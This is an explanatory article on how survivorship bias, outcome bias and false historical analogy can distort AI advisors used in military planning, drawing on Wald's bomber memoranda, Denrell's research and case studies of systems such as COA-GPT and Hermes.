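# Survivorship bias and false analogy in AI advisors that learn from historical successes

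## AI advisors and the history they draw on

An AI advisor is a computer system that proposes or rates courses of action for a person who then decides. Most current ones run on language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text, much of it history. Learning from history exposes an advisor to two errors. Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions from cases that passed a filter, such as winning, as if they were all the cases. A false analogy applies a lesson from a past case to a present one where the causes of the past outcome are absent or different. Both errors are much older than computers, and many of the best-known examples come from war and foreign policy.

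Suppose a staff officer asks a language model for three courses of action against an enemy brigade. The answer favours a double envelopment, an attack around both of the enemy's flanks at once, and cites the Battle of Cannae, where Hannibal's army surrounded and destroyed a larger Roman one in 216 BC. The history is correct, but the officer still does not know how often commanders who tried a double envelopment succeeded, or whether the conditions that made it work at Cannae hold in her case.

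People also draw on famous victories without any help from software. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) opens with an invented colonel who keeps drawing a Cannae-style envelopment on a whiteboard while a major queries a language model about fuel and feasibility. In this story the famous battle comes from a human and the objections come from the model, but the roles could be reversed, because the model's training text also includes accounts of Cannae.

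### Decision-support systems, language models and base rates

Armed forces class such advisors as decision-support systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines the AI version by six functions. The software takes in data of all kinds, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many people, and connects directly to existing systems. Much of this work concerns the present, such as where the enemy's vehicles are or which battery is about to run out of shells. History matters more for two other tasks, generating courses of action and forecasting how likely a given one is to succeed. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and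 colleagues, 2024) found both in proposals from government and industry.

A language model computes a likely continuation of a given text. Developers build one by running an enormous quantity of writing, the training text, through a network of adjustable numbers. The network predicts each next word, and the training program corrects the numbers after every wrong prediction. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, says the model learns patterns (which words occur together, how concepts relate) more than individual facts, though models can also recite passages that the training text repeats often. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, describe the training text as virtually everything humankind has published. What the model produces therefore depends partly on how often writers mention an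 event, and they mention some events, such as the battle of Cannae, a great deal.

The officer in the example lacks a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including failures. If commanders attempted forty comparable envelopments and twelve succeeded, the base rate is 30 percent, however famous the twelve are. Probasco and colleagues come close to the idea when they compare two ways of wording a warning. A system could display a 90 percent chance of an uprising, or it could report that unrest followed in 90 percent of the cases where certain indicators appeared. They prefer the frequency wording because it presents a record and leaves the prediction to the user. The frequency wording also lets a user ask which cases were counted.

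### How past successes reach an advisor

Successes can influence an AI advisor through its original training on general text, later training on chosen examples, a library it searches on request, rewards for winning in simulation, and lessons it writes from its own past runs. One advisor may combine several of these.

Commercial models already learn enough history from general text alone to use it in arguments. In February and March 2026, faculty panels at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers take after their core courses. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that all four passed, with average grades from B+ to A, although the college had supplied no syllabus or readings. Candidates must support their arguments with historical or contemporary examples, and the panels pressed the models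 for them. The test was small, and its eight volunteer examiners knew they were grading software. The rubric covered integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication, but not whether an example was typical of its kind.

No major model learns from victories alone. Military writers also dwell on disasters, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Napoleon's invasion of Russia and Gallipoli as examples of commanders' mistakes. The text probably contains less about attempts that achieved little and that nobody wrote up. The question for any advisor is therefore how far each route favours successes and how that affects the advice.

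Developers can skew a model further by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen body of text. According to *Generative AI and Military Applications*, a survey from the Indian defence institute IDSA, militaries seem to favour fine-tuning openly available models on text from their own field. Its examples include ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, built on an early version of Meta's Llama. Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) propose a specialised strategic-planning model, paired with a faster one for wargaming, and aim to train both for consistency with doctrine and for calibrated uncertainty. If developers choose fine-tuning examples from the plans that staff colleges admire, most of those examples will be plans that worked.

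In retrieval, software searches a library for passages that match the request and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. In 2024 the US Marine Corps was developing a system to work on the archive of its Center for Lessons Learned. An officer quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said the archive held after-action reports from "every exercise, deployment, operation" over decades. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planning exercise in which the model could draw on doctrine manuals and on earlier years' intelligence and operations summaries. Unlike a collection of celebrated victories, routine records of this kind include exercises and operations that were uneventful or failed, provided that units reported them candidly.

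In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated world, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Scale AI, a company that sells such systems to the US military, advertises agents that run millions of simulations to "maximize the probability of victory". Lost battles lower the score of the choices that led to them, so this method is the least vulnerable to missing failures. Its weak point is the simulator. Probasco and colleagues note that simulated data is only as good as its likeness to reality, which engineers can check for a missile or a ship but hardly for a political decision.

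Some systems write notes on their own earlier runs and consult them later. If they keep notes only from successful runs, the history they draw on is selective.

### COA-GPT and Hermes

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an assistant built at the US Army Research Laboratory to draft courses of action in seconds. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo without further training. All the military guidance is in the prompt, which contains the format for orders and a few sentences listing six forms of maneuver (including envelopment), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The prompt mentions no past battle. Gallitelli describes the underlying models as already trained in doctrine, but the published prompt shows that the doctrine excerpts are sent with each request.

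Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT's plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. An armoured task force had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or for a retreat back across. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Working from text alone and without human comments, COA-GPT had a higher average score than every earlier AI system, including one trained by reinforcement learning over 112,000 simulated battles. With human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's mean score. It also lost more friendly units than the other systems. The researchers suggest this may be because it gave its orders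 once at the start, while the others could adjust throughout.

The history that COA-GPT draws on comes partly from doctrine, which armies distil from past operations, and partly from GPT-4-Turbo's general training text. Gallitelli notes that Clausewitz wanted commanders to use doctrine to train their judgement, never as a formula. The game score reveals little about the influence of either source, because it measures how well a plan does against one scripted opponent holding fixed positions. If the model proposes an envelopment, the score doesn't show whether it did so because the terrain favoured one or because its training text is full of famous ones. Gallitelli objects that the scoring assumes a battlefield without fog or friction, so the system may produce plans that are perfect for the simulated world but do not transfer to a real one. COA-GPT has since moved beyond the laboratory. The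 U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes it as part of the service's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California.

Hermes, the system that Jensen and Tadross describe, came out of a planning exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. A volunteer team from Scale AI loaded a language model with doctrinal publications, open-source intelligence, academic work on deterrence and the adversary's doctrine. Jensen and Tadross say the texts were "loaded", while IDSA says the model was trained on them, so it is not clear whether Hermes used retrieval, fine-tuning or both. Students asked it about regional economic links, how a given country uses its submarines and what a joint blockade is.

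The material lacked historical case studies, and Jensen and Tadross wanted them added. They expect that comparing many cases with the present one would help planners avoid faulty analogies, and it might. In their example, a planner asks how historical blockades were defeated. But a faithful search would return only defeated blockades, even if the library were perfectly balanced. It would omit the blockades that held and what the blockaded side tried against them, which may well have been the same methods. To get a base rate, the planner has to ask for every attempt to break a blockade and count how many succeeded.

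### What armed forces and foreign ministries use in 2026

The most widespread tool in the United States is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose internal AI platform, which had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It started with Google's Gemini, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok in September. The user count does not separate people who ask for courses of action from those who want help with a memo. Anyone who does ask for courses of action gets an answer shaped by general training text, whatever else the platform adds.

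Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known dedicated decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every US combatant command had licences for it by early 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury. Maven's documented successes are in targeting, where current sensor data matters far more than data from old campaigns.

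Thunderforge is closer to the officer's request. Scale AI is building the system for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would draft operations plans, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages and risks. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, Scale AI advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time and cites results from both commands. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's account of DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment, also emphasizes speed. Machines produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of those from the best system were viable, compared with 48 percent of those from humans, who took about 19 minutes. Viable here means that a plan is tactically valid and could be carried out, so these percentages don't measure how often such plans win.

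Officers now start using these tools early. In War on the Rocks, a faculty member and a graduate of the Marine Command and Staff College describe giving a few students a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–2025. The Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* reports that the director of the Expeditionary Warfare School ordered students to plan with AI by February 2026.

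Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, and Chinese experiments at the tactical and strategic levels. IDSA describes a "virtual commander" at China's Joint Operations College. Officers in simulated exercises can submit their plans to it for a decision. Gallitelli cites a report that a Russian military institute is working on a command system that generates battle plans and improves by "self-teaching".

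There is much less public evidence about how foreign ministries use AI. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a Harvard study group, states that governments have begun building AI into their "diplomatic toolkits" and decision-making. That statement is too general to show which ministries use which systems, or for what.

### How little combat data there is

All of these systems face a shortage of data that engineering cannot fix. In its summary for commanders, CSET warns that an AI system's ability to predict outcomes in war may be limited because data about war is limited, and the data that exists is skewed by deception and by where sensors are located. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with weather forecasting, which has vast measurements of what it predicts and a good physical theory. Recorded instances of an outcome such as an uprising number "hundreds at most". They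 add that few battle models, other than purely physical ones, have ever been adequately validated. When observations are this scarce, they rate traditional intelligence analysis above AI because an analyst can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case.

Data on battles is also scarce. Gallitelli refers to a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which underlies one of the standard quantitative studies of conventional combat. Suppose an analyst describes each battle by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the attacker had surprise or the larger force. There are 32 possible combinations, so each would contain about 23 battles if they were spread evenly. A success rate of around 60 percent in 23 battles has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be 40 or 80 percent. With ten features, there are 1,024 combinations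 and less than one battle per combination on average. A model that fits such data closely is likely to overfit, meaning that it reproduces chance patterns in its few examples and fails on new ones.

Past data can also become a poor guide when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues recall that models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Similarly, a database of battles that ends in 1991 includes none fought with today's small drones.

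A language model's training text holds far more about war than a table of 752 rows, but much of it covers the same events, so it does less to relieve the shortage of cases than its volume suggests. Ten thousand pages on Cannae can teach a model a great deal about that battle, but they still count as one case when estimating a base rate.

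## Survivorship bias: reasoning from winners alone

The officer who asked for a plan against an enemy brigade wants to know how likely a double envelopment is to succeed. If she studies only famous victories, she can learn at most how common the maneuver was among winners. She wants P(success | feature), the chance that a plan succeeds given that it has a certain feature. The victories can help her estimate P(feature | success), the chance that a plan had the feature given that it succeeded. In its simplest form, survivorship bias is mistaking P(feature | success) for P(success | feature).

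The two can be very different. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, illustrates this to his business students with toothbrushing. All successful executives brush their teeth, so P(brushing | success) is close to 100 percent. Unsuccessful executives brush theirs too, and nobody thinks brushing causes success.

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

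P(success | feature) = P(feature | success) × P(success) / P(feature)

The two extra terms are the overall success rate and the share of all attempts, including failures, that had the feature, and neither can be calculated from a list of successes alone.

Sometimes a planner needs less information, because the only question is whether a feature goes with better odds of success. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, rearrange Bayes' rule to show that a feature goes with better odds exactly when it is more common among successes than among all attempts. If few startup founders dropped out of college but many successful founders did, a bet on a dropout makes sense. The test requires a representative set of successes and a good estimate of how common the feature is overall. Popular success stories rarely supply either, because writers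 pick successes that display the feature they want to write about. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which four of five showcased successes have the feature, but only six of all seventeen successes do. Across the whole population, people with the feature fail more often than they succeed.

### Wald and the returning bombers

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers show the statistician Abraham Wald where returning bombers have bullet holes. They plan to armour the fuselage, which has the most. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the bombers hit there never came back.

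Wald did work on this problem, at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of eight wartime memoranda, explains how to estimate the danger of a hit when only the surviving planes can be inspected. The fifth memorandum covers the separate parts of a plane, using invented numbers. In its example, 359 of 400 bombers return from a mission: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four.

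Wald first estimates q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit. He assumes that enemy fire caused every loss and, in this example, that earlier hits don't make later ones more dangerous. Then he imagines the same battle with dummy bullets, so that every plane comes home. The 68 planes that actually returned with one hit are a fraction q of those that would have returned with one hit in the imagined battle, the 29 with two hits are a fraction q² of those that would have returned with two, and so on. Dividing each count by its fraction gives the number of planes hit in each group, and these numbers must add up to the 160 planes that were lost or returned with hits. This gives a q of about 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane about 15 percent of the time.

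The second step compares where the survivors' 202 hits are with where hits would be expected. Wald assumes that each part's share of all hits equals its share of the plane's surface.

| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that a hit there downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
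| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The surviving planes had 39 of their 202 hits in the engines, though the engines' share of the surface area would predict about 54. Someone who counted only the holes would armour the fuselage, which had 78. Wald calculates the chance of surviving an engine hit by dividing the engines' share of observed hits by their share of the surface area, then multiplying by 0.85, the overall chance of surviving a hit. The result is 0.61. This formula is Bayes' rule, with survival as the success and the location of the hit as the feature.

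Wald also proves that the hits on returning planes are not enough to show which parts of a plane are most vulnerable. If every hit is in the front half, the enemy may never hit the back half, or every hit there may be fatal. The holes fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, Wald needs information from outside the sample, such as the known spread of the guns or a test with dummy bullets. He also needs to know how many planes set out. Historians who study famous victories have a harder problem than Wald because they usually have no list of the attempts and no measure of how likely each kind of attempt was to be remembered.

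The rest of the legend has less support. Casselman notes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that the memoranda contain no advice about armour. As he understands it, the group's general policy was to answer the questions it received and leave military decisions to the military. He also found no source for the officers' mistaken plan until the statistician Stephen Stigler directed him to a 1980 note by W. Allen Wallis, the group's wartime director. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes the note at length. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes had the most hits, and that Wald assumed, "on good evidence", that hits fell evenly over the plane. The memoranda therefore confirm Wald's reasoning, but the evidence for the officers' error is one man's recollection more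 than thirty years later. Neither source shows that anyone moved armour on Wald's advice, though analysts did apply his method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars.

The famous picture of an aeroplane covered in red dots is not Wald's either. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a web designer who put made-up dots on an aircraft outline around 2005 for conference talks. Some dots in the various versions are on the tanks near the engines, which the German air force regarded as a weak point. Real planes hit there would have been among the least likely to return.

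### A thousand invented battles

Wald's planes were filtered only by survival, while famous victories are filtered twice, first by whether the commander won and then by whether writers chose to retell the win. The second filter can bias the sample more than the first, as an invented example shows.

Suppose commanders fight 1,000 battles. They follow a cautious plan in 800 and win 60 percent of those, and they follow a bold plan in the other 200 and win 40 percent. Writers then turn 5 percent of the cautious wins and 50 percent of the bold wins into celebrated cases, because a daring victory makes a better story.

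| | Cautious plans | Bold plans | Total | Bold share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All battles | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Lost | 320 | 120 | 440 | 27% |
| Won | 480 | 80 | 560 | 14% |
| Won and celebrated | 24 | 40 | 64 | 62.5% |

Bold plans lose more often than they win and do worse than cautious ones, yet they account for 40 of the 64 celebrated victories. A reader who knows only those 64 could easily believe that boldness wins battles, and a model trained on them alone would have no defeats in its training data that might correct that impression.

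A careful reader could avoid this mistake with a complete list of victories. Bold plans make up 14 percent of wins but 20 percent of all battles, so boldness goes with worse odds by the test that Lifchits and colleagues derive. The same test gives the wrong answer when applied to the celebrated cases, 62.5 percent of which are bold. A much smaller difference in retelling than tenfold would also cause this reversal. With these success rates, the bold share of celebrated cases exceeds 20 percent whenever writers retell bold wins more than one and a half times as often as cautious ones.

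If the reader knew how often writers retell each kind of win, she could use Wald's method to undo the second filter. Dividing 40 by 0.5 recovers the 80 bold wins, and dividing 24 by 0.05 recovers the 480 cautious ones. In real history, nobody knows these rates with any precision.

Lifchits and colleagues tested whether people discount examples that they know someone has selected. They asked 1,317 online participants to bet on whether a college graduate or a dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company. One group first saw five successful founders who had graduated, another saw five who had dropped out, and a control group saw no examples. The first two groups saw the same five companies, each of which had both a graduate and a dropout among its founders. Spotify, for instance, had Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and Daniel Ek, who did not. The analysis included only participants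 who had correctly answered questions about how the examples were chosen and had acknowledged that a representative database would decide the bet.

Of the participants who had seen graduates, 87 percent bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen dropouts and 47 percent of the control group. The examples contained no usable information about the odds, so the rational response was to ignore them. Most participants were at least fairly confident, and many gave causes that nobody had suggested to them, such as the persistence of graduates or the creativity of dropouts.

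Forcing participants to choose between two options probably exaggerates the effect, since a slight change of mind can flip a bet. They also had only a dollar at stake and no professional knowledge, so a trained officer may do better. But the experiment suggests that a warning label on a set of success stories is a weak safeguard.

### Why risk looks good among survivors

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed that risky practices can look beneficial among surviving firms even if they have no effect on average performance. Survivorship bias can therefore arise even when people don't prefer exciting stories.

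Suppose 100 safe firms all score 0, and 100 risky firms score +10 or −10 with equal probability. Both groups average 0. Every firm that scores below −5 then goes out of business. A later observer finds 100 safe firms at 0 and about 50 risky firms at +10, and concludes that taking risks adds ten points. The observer would favour risk even if it were harmful. If the risky firms scored +8 or −12 instead, they would average −2, but the survivors would all score +8.

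Denrell argues that, among existing firms, unreliable or poorly informed practices will therefore look better than reliable and informed ones, and concentrating resources will look better than spreading them. According to Krakovsky, Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics. Denrell thought that a founder would also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad project can only lose a great deal of money if somebody persists with it and persuades others to fund it.

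Failures can disappear from view even when the organisation survives, because a company that abandons a losing strategy no longer shows up as an example of it. An army that drops a failed doctrine from its manuals removes evidence in a similar way, but the parallel is only partial because military writers also dwell on great disasters.

Even a complete record can mislead someone who studies only the top performers. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) discusses a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm whose results vary most, whatever its average. Suppose that a steady commander always scores 5, while each gambler scores 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. Against a single gambler, the steady commander comes first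 90 percent of the time. Against fifty gamblers, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one beats him, so historians who study the top performer will almost certainly study a gambler.

A later model by Denrell and Liu adds feedback that magnifies early luck, as when a song gets more airtime because it is already popular. The most successful can then be less able, on average, than those just below them. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American pop charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to reach only about number 40 to 45, and acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had better prospects. This is weaker evidence that such reversals happen to generals than that they happen at all, because it is uncertain whether any feedback in war is as strong as word of mouth in music.

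### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and publication bias

Survivorship bias concerns which cases a person sees, whereas outcome bias means rating a fully visible decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. *Fortune* ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) recounts that two years later, after Dell's results had slumped, commentators blamed complacency and hubris. They were explaining the same company, with no failures missing from their sample, but their account of its character changed with its results.

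Outcome bias can also undermine the obvious cure for survivorship bias, which is to add the missing failures. Denrell told Krakovsky that people describe essentially the same behaviour as visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't. If historians did this with the 1,000 battles, calling the 80 successful gambles "bold" and the 120 failed ones "reckless", a search for bold plans would still find a success rate of 100 percent, even with every battle in the archive. To prevent this, whoever compiles the cases has to classify the plans before looking at how they turned out.

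Hindsight bias makes past events seem more predictable than they were. People who know that the Romans lost at Cannae overestimate how confidently anyone could have predicted the defeat. They can make this mistake without blaming the Roman commanders, but it tends to contribute to outcome bias, because a commander who ignored a danger that seems obvious in hindsight looks careless.

Publication bias is the bias most similar to survivorship bias. Journals prefer studies with striking results, so a review of the published literature overstates the effects that researchers look for. Publication bias filters out studies, whereas survivorship bias in history filters out the events themselves. For example, a historian might study every battle of a war, find no link between boldness and victory, and be unable to get the paper published. Journal readers would then get a false picture even though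 every battle was on record.

### Marathon, Little Round Top and D-Day

Arguments about AI advice can themselves rest on selected victories. In *The End of Audacity?*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Salinas and Gioe (2025) worry that commanders who rely on AI will lose the will to take great risks. They build the case on three victories. At Marathon in 490 BC, about 10,000 Athenians and allies left high ground and charged more than 20,000 Persians. At Little Round Top in 1863, about 350 Union soldiers of the 20th Maine, almost out of ammunition, charged downhill with bayonets. In June 1944, General Eisenhower launched the D-Day landings in a brief gap between storms.

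They argue from these cases that armies adopting AI systems will become more cautious and predictable, and will lose opportunities that only a daring commander could take. Their reasoning is that bold decisions with slim chances have produced some of history's most decisive victories, but AI systems would have advised against all three operations because they favour options with high success rates and cannot measure morale, will or fear. They add that commanders tend to defer to systems that look authoritative, especially under time pressure.

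The three cases have the same defect as the 64 celebrated battles when used as evidence that boldness pays, and Salinas and Gioe acknowledge it. They name three audacious failures: the Allied landing at Gallipoli in 1915, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 (Operation Barbarossa), and Market Garden, the Allied airborne offensive in the Netherlands in 1944. They add that survivorship bias and soldiers' love of glory can distort how people see audacity. Including the failures gives three wins and three losses, but this doesn't show that bold operations succeed half the time, because all six are famous cases and not a random sample.

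Salinas and Gioe also claim that no algorithm would have advised these operations, but they do not test this on any system. They treat a low chance of success as a reason for a machine to reject a plan, but a program that maximises the chance of success has to compare the plan with its alternatives. If a charge has a 30 percent chance of success and holding the line has 10 percent, the program will recommend the charge. Salinas and Gioe supply much of the information such a comparison would need. They write that an outnumbered force that does nothing is certain to lose, and that close combat at Marathon favoured the heavily equipped Athenians and kept the Persians from using their arrows and cavalry. Before D-Day, the Allies had Atlantic weather data that the Germans lacked, which revealed a 36-hour break in the storm. Each day of delay also gave the defenders time and put secrecy at risk.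 A good estimate that included these facts might well have favoured attacking.

Little Round Top is their strongest case. The charge worked partly because it stunned the attackers, whose commander believed the defenders had received reinforcements, and no one could have predicted that with much confidence from the available data. Even so, the victory would not prove a pessimistic estimate wrong, because an estimate of a 30 percent chance implies that about three in ten such charges will succeed.

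The premise that AI is cautious by design is doubtful for language models. Their training text is full of admiring accounts of Marathon, so an advisor built on one might recommend daring plans too readily rather than too reluctantly.

The argument about institutions survives because it doesn't depend on the three victories. If inquiries after a defeat use the software's odds as evidence against the commander, later commanders will learn to follow the software, whether or not its odds are sound. An enemy could exploit an army that always picks the plan with the highest estimated success rate. Salinas and Gioe want systems to display their uncertainty and officers to learn when to override them. They also concede that better information might make commanders bolder. They don't measure how commanders with AI support behave, so the direction of the effect remains open.

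The harm from a loss of boldness also depends on how the bold commanders would have done with cautious plans, which success rates alone do not show. Suppose the 200 bold commanders in the 1,000 battles were in ordinary situations and would have won 60 percent of the time with cautious plans. They would then have won 120 battles instead of 80. But suppose they gambled because they were outnumbered or cornered, and would have won only 20 percent of the time with cautious plans. They would then have won 40. The table is the same in both cases, so an analyst has to compare bold and cautious plans in similar situations to tell which is true.

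### When winners alone are enough

One victory is enough to prove that something is possible, even without data on failures. Marathon shows that an outnumbered army can win by attacking, so an advisor that gave such attacks no chance would be wrong, though one that gave them a 10 percent chance could still be right. Salinas and Gioe conclude that some victories come only to those who take a great risk. This is also a claim about what is possible, and it is much easier to defend than a general recommendation of boldness.

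Winners are also the right cases for testing whether a condition is necessary, meaning that nobody succeeds without it. Suppose someone claims that no offensive succeeds without secure supplies. Offensives that had supplies and failed don't count against the claim, but a single success without them does. Confirming such a claim takes many cases. Even if 20 representative winners all had secure supplies, up to about 14 percent of all winners could still have lacked them, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Celebrated winners are not representative, so they support the claim less well. A condition can also pass the test and be useless as advice because people who fail meet it too, as with brushing one's teeth, which successful and unsuccessful executives both do.

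Copying successful people can be reasonable even when luck played a part. Liu and Tsay point out that the most successful people are often both luckier and more able than the rest, so an imitator may gain on balance. Imperfect copying also produces variations that can benefit a whole community. Copying fails when feedback magnifies luck so much that the most successful people are no longer the most able.

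When success is very rare, researchers can save effort by collecting many successes and only a sample of failures, as long as they correct for the imbalance. Lifchits and colleagues mention this method, which statisticians call case control. It would also work for the invented battles, where an analyst could keep all 560 victories and draw 44 of the 440 defeats at random. About 12 of those 44 would involve bold plans. Multiplying by ten gives 120 bold defeats, which together with the 80 bold victories gives the correct success rate of 40 percent. The analyst reads only a tenth of the defeats, but needs a list compiled without regard to fame to draw them at random.

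## What the historical record keeps and leaves out

Most lists of military attempts are incomplete. An attempt reaches a language model's training text only if commanders go ahead with it, a record survives, and later writers, teachers and archivists think it worth passing on. Some of these steps filter out failures and others filter out successes.

### Battles and wars that never happened

An outnumbered army that expects to lose will usually retreat or negotiate if it can, so the outnumbered armies that do fight are not typical. Suppose 100 outnumbered commanders consider attacking. Forty of them hold good ground and would win half the time, while the other sixty would win one time in ten. If only the forty attack, historians find 40 battles and 20 victories, or 50 percent. If all 100 had attacked, 26 would have won. An advisor that applied the 50 percent figure to any outnumbered force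 would estimate nearly twice the true average chance of winning, and even a complete archive of battles would not reveal the mistake.

The bias can also make a strategy look worse than it is. If most outnumbered armies fight because they are trapped, the record understates how well a smaller force can do when its commander can choose when to attack.

A list of wars leaves out the cases where deterrence worked. Suppose a government threatens retaliation in 50 crises and the other side backs down in 40. The list would contain the ten failures and none of the successes, so an advisor that learned only from wars would underestimate how well threats work. Records of crises help, since diplomats write a great deal even when no fighting follows. But a threat so credible that no rival ever tests it leaves almost no record, and when a rival doesn't attack, historians often cannot tell whether it ever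 meant to. It is therefore very hard to measure how many successes are missing.

### What survives, and who wrote it

Researchers can sometimes use surviving records to estimate how many others have been lost. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) counted the surviving manuscripts of medieval heroic and chivalric tales in six European languages. They then applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed others altogether.

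The researchers found 799 tales in 3,648 manuscripts. Of these tales, 326 survive in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two. The method estimates the number of lost tales by squaring the first figure and dividing by twice the second:

326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372

About 1,170 tales therefore once existed, of which 68 percent survive. Extending the method to manuscripts gives an estimate of about 40,600 originals, of which 9 percent survive. The method gives a minimum for losses, so they may have been greater. An estimated 81 percent of Irish tales survive, compared with 39 percent of English ones.

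Tales survive at a much higher rate than manuscripts because a tale with fifty copies can lose 45 and still reach modern readers, while a tale with one copy is lost when that copy is. Records of war probably survive in the same way. A victory that appears in many chronicles is likely to outlast a skirmish that appears in one letter, so early fame can keep a case on record for centuries. The method estimates how much is missing but not what it contained, so a historian could not use it to learn whether the lost campaigns ended badly.

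Governments can also stop people from writing things down. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) tracks articles containing the word "killed". In two Italian newspapers, reports of deaths inside the country dropped between 1923 and 1945, which the study attributes to Fascist censorship. Someone who relied on those newspapers alone would think Italy had become safer.

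National loyalties can produce one-sided accounts even without censorship. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examines Wikipedia articles about the Battle of Posada, where Wallachia, now part of Romania, defeated Hungary in 1330. A language model classified how the articles used each of 119 citations, and human annotators who checked many of the results mostly agreed with it. In the Romanian edition, 91 percent of citations supported the Romanian view and 2 percent the Hungarian view. In the Hungarian edition, the figures were 23 and 25 percent. In the English edition, 32 percent were pro-Romanian and none were pro-Hungarian. Only two of the 119 sources appeared in more than one edition, partly because editors cite books in languages they can read. This pattern fits the saying that victors write history, but it comes from a single battle.

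Sometimes the two sides disagree about who succeeded. In 1462 Vlad the Impaler attacked an Ottoman camp at Târgoviște by night. Creanga and colleagues contrast a Romanian claim that the attack was a victory with a Turkish claim that it was a failed assassination. An analyst who wants a success rate for night raids has to choose between these claims or leave the case out. When the researchers asked a language model to summarise the conflicting claims, it often adopted one side's version. When they told it to preserve the disagreement and attribute each claim, its neutrality score rose from 0.47 to 1.00. Another instance of a language model assigned those scores, so they are weak evidence of neutrality, but the instruction is easy to add.

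### How later writers explain and teach an outcome

Writers usually know how an event ended before they decide which details to keep. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) describes the experiment that began research on hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. He told some of them that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won and others that the war had ended in stalemate. Each group rated the outcome it had heard as the most likely, even though he had asked them to ignore it.

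A leading explanation is that people who know an outcome look for causes that fit it and give them more weight. A historian who did this would report the warning signs that preceded a defeat and skip similar signs that preceded a victory. An advisor that compared the two accounts would conclude that such signs predict defeat. Adding more accounts of defeats to the library would not help, because each account is itself distorted.

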